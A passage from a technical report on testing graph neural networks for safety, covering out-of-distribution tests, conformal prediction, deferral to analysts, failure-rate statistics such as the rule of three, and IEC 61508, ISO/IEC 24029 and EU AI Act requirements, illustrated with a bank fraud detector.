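Leaving out classes is convenient because it works with any labelled dataset that has enough classes. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester hides the labels of the left-out classes during training and later checks whether the model is unsure about their nodes. The nodes stay in the training graph, so the model has already processed their features and links. In real use, the model may face inputs that were absent from the training graph, such as a fraud scheme that starts after a bank has trained its model.

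A new fraud scheme is usually a new form of an old class. Its correct label is still "fraudulent", and the danger is that the model labels it "honest". A test that leaves one class out of training can't be run on a detector with two classes, because only one class would remain.

Other choices give very different results. Wu and colleagues trained on arXiv papers from before 2015 and used papers from after 2017 as unfamiliar inputs. AUROC was 0.711 and FPR95 was 87%, so a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 87% of the other. When they trained on one regional network of Twitch users and tested on others, AUROC was 0.668. It rose to 0.954 when training also included another regional network as an example of unfamiliar data. On arXiv, using papers from 2015 and 2016 in the same way raised AUROC only to 0.748. Adding such examples helps only if the bank has some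 that resemble the next hazard.

Left-out classes aren't always the easier test. In Tolloso and Bacciu's experiments, the same method scored 0.711 on later arXiv papers but 0.353 on left-out arXiv classes, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

*Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini et al., 2026) compared three kinds of unfamiliar input on PubMed. The table gives AUROC for four uncertainty scores.

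| Score | Left-out classes | Features with random zeros and ones | Features with bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-BGCN-K, model uncertainty | 0.500 | 0.288 | 1.000 |
| S-BGCN-K, data uncertainty | 0.627 | 0.679 | 0.001 |
| GPN, model uncertainty | 0.769 | 0.638 | 0.642 |
| CUQ-APPNP, model uncertainty | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.994 |

The first score is perfect on some tests and useless or misleading on others. Testing only with Gaussian noise would have favored it over GPN, the best of the four at detecting left-out classes. Meneghini and colleagues argue that such tests don't show whether a score measures a lack of knowledge, and propose checking whether the score shrinks as the model is trained on more of the same kind of graph. Ensembles trained on resampled graphs did better on this check than ordinary ensembles.

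Even so, the older tests remain in use. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (Xu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new detector on the tests that Wu and colleagues introduced. A bank would learn more from inputs like the hazardous ones it faces, such as accounts from later months, customers of a bank it has just bought, or records from a faulty feed. The degree, time and scaffold splits that Guo and colleagues use to measure accuracy could also be used to test detectors.

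### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, apply it to GNNs as follows:

1. Train the model, and keep aside n calibration nodes whose labels it hasn't seen.
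2. Give each calibration node a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability of the correct class.
3. For a permitted miss rate α, sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new node, include every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a bank has nine calibration accounts with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and allows its prediction sets to miss the true class 20% of the time. The threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, so a set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives an account a 90% probability of fraud, the set is {fraudulent}. If it gives a 55% probability, the set contains both classes, and the bank sends the account to an analyst.

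The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, a guarantee that researchers call coverage. Coverage requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration nodes and the new node is equally likely. The new node's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the ranking, so it falls within the first eight with 80% probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the sets get larger.

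Nodes in a graph influence one another, so exchangeability isn't obvious. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds if the graph is fixed, nodes are randomly assigned to calibration or testing, and the model ignores the order of the nodes. Test nodes may take part in message passing during training. Their method reached its target of 95% coverage on all eight node-classification datasets, while prediction sets built from temperature-scaled probabilities covered only 89.9% on PubMed. They also train a second GNN to make the sets smaller, which reduced the average on Cora from 3.80 classes to 1.76.

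A bank's data often violate these conditions. Its labelled accounts are mainly those someone chose to investigate, and new customers arrive after calibration. Deliberate changes to the data also violate them, and *EvA* includes an attack designed to break conformal sets.

The sets can still make an attack harder. After the decoy payment to D, A's fraud probability of 0.47 is still above 0.40, so A's set contains both labels and an analyst reviews the account. If A also pays the shops E and F, the probability drops to 0.36, the set becomes {honest}, and A passes without review, so the criminal needs three new payments instead of one.

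### Failures that average coverage hides

The guarantee is for average coverage across all nodes. If 2% of accounts are fraudulent, a method can reach 95% coverage by including the correct label in its prediction sets for 97% of honest accounts and no fraudulent ones. If fraud then rises to 10% of accounts, coverage falls to 87%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that, on medical images too, coverage isn't guaranteed for individual classes and the guarantee fails when the mix of classes changes.

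Poorly connected nodes can have the same problem. On Cora, ordinary conformal prediction had 95% coverage overall but only 78% in the worst slice of nodes sorted by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. Huang and colleagues' second GNN raised this to 94%. A bank can also calibrate each group separately, but for a 95% target it needs at least 19 labelled examples per group. With fewer, the required position is past the last score, so every set must include every label.

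Sets with both labels also hide errors. They always contain the right answer, so they never count as misses, and all the permitted misses can fall on the other accounts. If 30% of accounts get both labels and coverage is exactly 80%, the missed 20% all fall among the other 70%, so the model is wrong on 29% of the accounts it handles alone.

In *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026) tested coverage on growing graphs. They trained a GNN on about a tenth of the nodes, used the next 200 for calibration and added the rest one at a time. The target coverage was 90%. The table shows the coverage achieved, with the average set size in brackets.

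| Network | DAPS | SNAPS | NAPS-U | GLocalCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, 6 classes | 73.4% (2.1) | 76.7% (2.0) | 100% (6.0) | 90.0% (3.0) |
| PubMed, 3 classes | 83.0% (1.0) | 85.2% (1.0) | 100% (3.0) | 90.0% (1.2) |
| arXiv, 40 classes | 86.5% (6.2) | 86.1% (6.1) | 100% (40.0) | 90.0% (10.6) |

DAPS and SNAPS were designed mainly for fixed graphs, so their guarantees do not extend to this test. NAPS-U achieved full coverage by including almost every class in its prediction sets. On CiteSeer the nodes arrived in random order, so the growth of the graph itself may have caused the loss of coverage.

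GLocalCP, the paper's own method, adjusts its threshold after each prediction. With a step of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold is stable when one prediction in ten misses. A second adjustment applies mainly to similar nodes. The method keeps long-run coverage near the target even if the data change, but it requires the correct label after every prediction. A bank may wait months to learn that an account was fraudulent, and may never find out if nobody investigates it.

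Xu and colleagues also measured the largest gap between coverage and target among similar items. In link prediction on CiteSeer, an older method, RR-Mondrian, covered 91.1% on average, but its gap was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for GLocalCP. The comparison favours GLocalCP because it is designed to reduce this gap. A small gap also doesn't guarantee coverage for each class.

Coverage can fall much further when the data change. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses tabular COVID-19 data rather than graphs, coverage was close to 90% in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% after the change. Updating the threshold restored average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) instead weights calibration nodes differently and bounds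 the loss of coverage by how much the data have changed.

### Handing cases to a person

Deferral helps only if the person does better than the model on the cases it refers. In the table of ten predictions, suppose the bank refers accounts 6–10 to analysts. The model makes two errors on those accounts and one on the other five. If analysts misjudge 10% of the referred accounts, the expected total is 1.5 errors, half of what the model makes alone. If they misjudge 40%, the expected total is three, the same as without deferral. Referred cases tend to be hard, so an analyst's accuracy on ordinary accounts is a poor guide to their accuracy on referred ones.

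*AbstainGNN* and *Predict Confidently, Predict Right* (2025), which covers graphs that change over time, both train models to minimize errors while handling a chosen share of cases. They measure risk only on the cases the model handles, so they leave out the mistakes of the analysts who review the rest and the cost of their time. A bank could measure both by mixing accounts with known answers into the analysts' normal queue.

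The queue also limits which detectors are usable. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 20% of familiar ones. It refers 20,750 accounts, but only 950 of them are unfamiliar. If the analysts can review 2,000, the bank needs to know the model's error rate on the other 98,000, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 provides. Fraudsters could also fill the queue by opening many odd-looking but harmless accounts, so the bank should measure the error rate again with the queue full.

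## How many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose a bank wants to know how often its fraud detector is wrong about accounts that no analyst reviews. Investigators check 300 of these accounts at random and find no errors. The detector could still be wrong about one account in 200, because a detector with that error rate has a 22% chance of getting all 300 right.

### What a test without failures supports

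If a model's failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 tests without a failure support an error rate below 1%, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs 30,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

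The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has yet had a certain complication. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in drug trials. The rule also works for subgroups, but each needs enough tests of its own. If only 20 of the 300 accounts have few links, the result for that group supports only the claim that its error rate is below about 14%.

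A tester who runs only the minimum number of tests will often reject good models. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a tenth of the failure rate that the 1% claim allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.6%. If the tester instead runs 474 tests and allows one failure, the claim is just as strong and the same model passes 92% of the time.

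Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence of safety when the developer tried many models and chose one that passed. If a developer runs 300 tests on each of 20 models that all fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes without a failure. The developer therefore needs new tests for the chosen model.

Earlier experience can reduce the number of tests needed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines how prior knowledge should affect the conclusion when no failures occur. If the bank first treats every failure rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives almost the same limit as the rule of three. If it instead counts its experience with older detectors as 600 tests without a failure, 300 new tests without a failure lower the limit to 0.33%. Two thirds of the evidence then comes from the past, and that part may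 be worthless if fraudsters have changed their methods.

### Why nodes of one graph are not independent tests

The rule of three requires independent tests, but nodes in the same graph tend to succeed or fail together. They share a trained model, so one unlucky training run can affect them all. They also share neighbours, so one altered link can affect several.

Survey statisticians correct for such dependence with the design effect, which is the variance of an average divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent results. For clusters of m results with correlation ρ within each cluster,

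design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of tests = n / design effect.

The benchmark of Ngo and colleagues attacks 50 nodes in each of 15 training runs, which gives 750 results. If no attack succeeded and the results were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. If results from the same run had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9, so the 750 results would be equivalent to about 127 independent ones and the limit would rise to 2.4%.

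| Correlation within a run | Effective number of tests | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 503 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 127 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |

A tester who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation from the same data, because every result is identical. Tests with some failures allow a rough estimate. If 50 nodes fail independently at a rate p, the failure rates of different runs should have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/50). We can compare this with the spread that Ngo and colleagues report for one change per node, made after training, to estimate the correlation.

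| Attack and model | Network | Failure rate | Expected spread (points) | Reported spread (points) | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack on GNNGuard | Cora | 6.8% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| PRBCD on GCN | Squirrel | 69.9% | 6.5 | 10.8 | 0.04 |
| Nettack on GIN | PubMed | 33.6% | 6.7 | 22.8 | 0.22 |
| Simple attack on GCN | Squirrel | 24.9% | 6.1 | 33.1 | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.1 is therefore plausible, but no single value suits every test. These estimates are probably too low, because each run deliberately includes both easy and hard targets, which makes the runs more alike. For some attacks on a GCN on Cora, results varied less between runs than they would if the nodes were independent.

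The rule also assumes that the tester picked the nodes at random, which is true of only ten in each run. Only 150 of the benchmark's 750 results can therefore support a claim about typical nodes. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, those 150 count as 79 independent results, and a perfect score would support a failure rate below 3.8%.

Ngo and colleagues recorded a perfect score for GNNGuard on Chameleon, but the defence had deleted every edge. The score covers 52,500 results across seven attacks, five budgets and two timings. Because the deletion explains all of them, they amount to little more than a single test, and they don't support the failure rate of below one in 17,500 that the rule of three would give for independent results.

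### Nodes, training runs, splits and whole graphs

A measured failure rate varies for several reasons, and repeating one part of a test reduces only some of the variation. Suppose a tester uses G graphs, S splits of each graph, R training runs per split and T nodes per run. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average failure rate is

V = V_graph/G + V_split/(GS) + V_run/(GSR) + V_node/(GSRT).

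In an invented example, failure rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between graphs, 4 between splits and 3 between training runs. Individual nodes fail 30% of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 46 points. The table uses five splits and three runs for each graph and gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Test | Standard error, ignoring differences between graphs | Full standard error |
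|---|---|---|
| One graph, 50 nodes per run | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| One graph, 500 nodes per run | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Two graphs, 50 nodes per run | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Ten graphs, 50 nodes per run | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Adding a second graph helps far more than testing ten times as many nodes. With a single graph, the tester can't estimate how much results vary between graphs. If that graph is easy, every result is too favourable by the same amount, and the spread between results looks normal. New splits don't reveal this, because they rearrange the same nodes and edges. When 80% of nodes are used for testing, two random splits also share about 80% of their test nodes.

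Differences between real graphs can be much larger than in this example. When Nettack made one change per node after training, the GCN misclassified 28% to 34% of targets on the three small citation networks, but only 2% on Squirrel and 3% on Chameleon. A tester who used only the citation networks would have concluded that the choice of graph hardly matters. Another attack, FGA, made the GCN misclassify 62% of targets on both Squirrel and Chameleon.

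The rule of three applies to whole graphs too. If a company tests its detector on payment graphs from 20 unrelated banks and it never fails, it could still fail at up to about 14% of similar banks. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing 300 banks without a failure. Monthly snapshots from one bank are easier to get, but they are not independent because they share most of their customers. Molecules are easier to test this way because each one is a separate graph, although those with the same scaffold may still form clusters.

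### Estimating rare failures

Attacks can be too slow for large tests. Nettack needed 21 minutes to make one change on the arXiv network, so 30,000 such attacks would take more than a year on one machine. Testers can save time with importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to cause failures and corrects for this afterwards.

Suppose one account in 10,000 has three decoy payments. A random sample of 2,000 accounts would probably contain none. The tester instead picks 1,000 accounts with three decoys and 1,000 ordinary ones. The model fails on 300 of the first group and none of the second. Weighting each group's failure rate by how common its accounts are gives an estimated overall rate of 0.0001 × 30%, or three failures in 100,000 accounts.

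The estimate is accurate only if the figure of one in 10,000 is accurate. It also covers only the kind of failure that the tester thought of. The 1,000 ordinary accounts show that the failure rate on such accounts is below 0.3%, a limit 100 times as high as the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore good for measuring a known danger, but it provides only weak evidence that no other danger exists.

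Multi-level splitting doesn't require the tester to know in advance which inputs are dangerous. ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, lists it among methods for estimating the probability that a model violates a robustness requirement. For one node in a graph, it could work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random alterations of the graph and record the node's classification margin on each.
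2. Keep the 100 altered graphs with the lowest margins.
3. Copy these and alter the copies at random until there are 1,000 graphs again, rejecting any change that raises a margin above the highest of the 100. The random changes must preserve the relative probabilities of the graphs that remain.
4. Repeat the selection until a tenth or more of the graphs have a negative margin.

Each selection keeps a tenth of the graphs. If 30% of the graphs fail after four selections, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, again three in 100,000. This takes at least 5,000 runs of the model. Random testing would find 0.15 failures on average in 5,000 runs.

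The method works best when margins shrink gradually before a prediction flips. A defence that deletes suspicious edges can leave the margin unchanged until one harmful edge gets through, so the margin can't guide the search. The copies can also cluster around one kind of failure and miss another, which makes the estimate too low. ISO notes that these methods can provide counterexamples but, unlike formal proofs, are not sound. The result also depends on which random changes are used, and it doesn't apply to a fraudster, who chooses changes deliberately.

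### When hazard frequencies matter more than test results

Because the risk formula has a separate term for each hazard, a bank can test the hazards one at a time, which can save a lot of effort. If a hazard affects one input in 1,000 and is allowed to cause failures on at most one in 10,000 of all inputs, the model can fail on up to 10% of affected inputs. Thirty independent tests on affected inputs without a failure are enough to support that 10% limit. Ordinary inputs still need about 30,000 tests for a limit of one in 10,000.

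When a safety claim covers several hazards, each limit needs a higher confidence level than it would alone. If a bank sets five limits at 95% confidence each, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%. Setting each at 99% guarantees at least 95% confidence overall, but raises the number of tests needed for a 1% limit from 300 to about 460 per hazard.

More tests don't help much if the bank doesn't know how common a hazard is. Detector Q from the earlier example failed on 15% of camouflaged accounts, and each failure cost $1,000. The table gives the expected loss per 100,000 accounts, with 95% intervals that reflect only the uncertainty in the failure rate.

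| Share of accounts with camouflage | After 1,000 independent tests | After 100,000 independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,800–17,200 | $14,800–15,200 |
| 1% | $128,000–172,000 | $148,000–152,000 |

Running a hundred times as many tests would narrow each range to a tenth of its width, but the two rows would still differ by a factor of ten. The bank would learn more by investigating random accounts to find out how common camouflage is. If it finds four cases among 2,000 accounts, the 95% interval for the frequency is 0.05% to 0.51%. That includes 0.32%, the frequency at which P and Q are equally safe, so the bank can't tell which is better. With 40 cases among 20,000 accounts, the interval is 0.14% to 0.27%, which favours P.

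This assumes that investigators recognise every camouflaged account. If they miss half of these accounts, the true range is 0.28% to 0.54%, and the choice is undecided again.

### Failure-rate targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a plant when pressure gets too high. It sets numerical targets at four safety integrity levels (SILs), which the instrument maker PR electronics lists on a poster. Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, explains that the targets per demand are for functions that have to act at most once a year. The hourly targets are for functions that act more often. The rule of three gives the amount of testing each target would need.

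| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, below | Tests without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Operation without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

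A GNN that helps control a power grid might process 1,000 inputs an hour. If every wrong output were dangerous, even SIL 1 would allow only one error in 100 million inputs, and the operator would need 300 million independent tests. A backup system that catches most errors would make the target much easier to meet.

Engineers usually show that hardware meets these targets by calculation rather than by testing the finished system thousands of times. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) describes calculations for random hardware failures, in which regular inspections and automatic fault detection lower the estimated probability of failure. Redundancy also lowers it, since two devices that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent.

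These calculations don't carry over to a trained network because its errors are systematic. The same input normally produces the same wrong answer. Adding a second network may not help much, since the GNNs in Vieira and colleagues' ensembles mostly agreed even when they were wrong. According to ABB, which makes industrial control systems, meeting a SIL also requires engineers to look beyond the failure figure to the system's architecture and its "systematic capability", which concerns protection against design errors.

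The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Voting on the main part of the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition clarifies how AI fits into its scope. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes and covers "class II" only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The new edition requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but has no further binding requirements for it. The SIL targets therefore don't set a tolerable success rate for a deliberate attack on a GNN.

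### Thresholds without numbers in ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives background on existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal proofs. Part 3 is the draft that includes multi-level splitting. Its first round of voting has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development.

Part 3 requires an organisation to define the conditions of use, choose a threshold before testing and justify it. For rare failures, the threshold is a "critical probability". The draft gives no values for these thresholds, no required confidence level and no minimum number of tests. Leaving the threshold open is reasonable because the tolerable failure rate depends on the harm a failure would cause, and the standard covers applications as different as speech recognition and sensor networks.

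Leaving out the confidence level is harder to defend. In one type of test, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A model that passes all ten of its tests has a measured rate of zero, so it meets any threshold above zero. But ten passes only rule out failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. The standard could prevent this by comparing the upper confidence limit with the threshold instead.

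The draft also assumes that inputs are independent when it measures whether outputs stay stable, but nodes in the same graph are not independent. Other requirements suit GNNs better. Testers must examine meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones, and organisations must regularly repeat the assessment with data from actual use.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

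Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, maximum failure rate or number of tests. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the legal terms with machine-learning research to inform that work and the technical standards that will support the law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and credit assessment. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly,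 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Only some GNNs in these areas are high-risk. The amendment narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A model that prevents dangerous overloads in a power grid could qualify, but one that only improves efficiency would not. Annex III's entry on credit assessment exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's detector would probably not be high-risk on that ground.

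Lawmakers considered tying the new dates to the availability of standards but dropped the link, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The duties will apply on the fixed dates even if the standards aren't ready. A company that sells a GNN for grid protection may therefore have to decide for itself which failure rate is "appropriate" and how many tests, on how many grids, are enough to show that the GNN meets it.
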